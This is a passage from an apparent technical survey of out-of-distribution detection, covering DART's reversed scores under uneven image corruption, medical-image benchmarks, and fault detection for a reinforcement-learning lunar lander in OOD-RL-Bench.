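This adaptability makes DART depend on the mix of familiar and novel images, much like the batch methods in few-shot tests. In the main experiments, half of the images in each batch are novel. With clean iNaturalist images as the novel set, AUROC was 96.5% at that proportion but 70.3% when only a tenth of the images were novel. Starting with five balanced batches and then updating the prototypes more slowly restored it to 96.2%, though a deployed system could not arrange balanced batches without knowing which images were novel. When the novel images came from all five datasets at once, AUROC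 was 68.1%.

DART fails most strikingly when known images are more corrupted than novel ones. When the known ImageNet images and the novel iNaturalist images were both severely corrupted, AUROC was 90.4%. When the known images were severely corrupted but the novel ones only mildly, it was 0.29%. An AUROC that low means DART separated the two groups almost perfectly but in reverse, scoring the known images as more novel than the novel ones.

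The likely cause is the softmax score that DART starts from. Severely corrupted known images probably get less confident predictions than mildly corrupted novel ones, so the initial prototypes are reversed. DART checks for reversed prototypes every tenth batch and swaps them if necessary, but the check also relies on softmax scores, so it fails for the same reason. The researchers consider such uneven corruption unlikely when all images come from one environment, but it seems possible. If a wildlife camera records the known animals at night and a new species by day, the known images will be darker and noisier.

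### Medical images, text and agents

*OpenMIBOOD* evaluated 24 existing detectors on 14 medical datasets, covering changed conditions as well as near and far novelty, and found that conclusions from natural-image benchmarks did not carry over. In text, a stronger representation still helped in at least one case, when Barkley and colleagues compared an old language model with a much newer one on requests to a digital assistant.

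Detection changes more fundamentally when the system acts, because an agent's actions, unlike a classifier's mistakes, help determine its next input. An anomaly may also lie in how one state leads to the next, even when each state looks normal on its own. *OOD-RL-Bench* tests eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in a simulated lunar lander controlled by an agent trained with reinforcement learning. The benchmark creates some anomalies by altering recorded observations, but it introduces faults in the lander's actions or dynamics while the simulation runs, because the agent would react to them and end up in different states.

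The invariance limit also applies here, in a different form. Suppose the lander's speed is 5, and firing its engine normally reduces the speed by 2. If a fault halves the engine's power, the speed becomes 4 instead of 3. Both 5 and 4 are ordinary speeds, so a detector that scores each state separately flags neither. A detector that also takes the action as input can predict a speed of 3 and measure an error of 1.

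One of the eight detectors works in this way. It trains several models to predict the next state $s_{t+1}$ from the current state and action, draws several predictions $\hat s_{t+1}^{(m,k)}$ from each model $m$, and uses the smallest error as its anomaly score:

$$z_t=\min_{m,k}\big\lVert s_{t+1}-\hat s_{t+1}^{(m,k)}\big\rVert^2$$

Here a higher score means a less familiar transition. Taking the smallest error avoids an alarm whenever at least one prediction fits what happened, but it lets a small fault go undetected if the predictions vary widely.

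*OOD-RL-Bench* also has to adapt AUROC, because a lander's normal states change during its descent and scores late in a flight may differ from early ones even without a fault. It compares scores after the start of an anomaly with scores from normal flights at the same time steps. Several detectors accurately identified disturbed observations and abrupt changes of regime. Even with this correction, delayed observations and changes in how the lander responds to actions remained difficult to detect. A delayed observation is a real state from a moment earlier, so it looks normal by itself.
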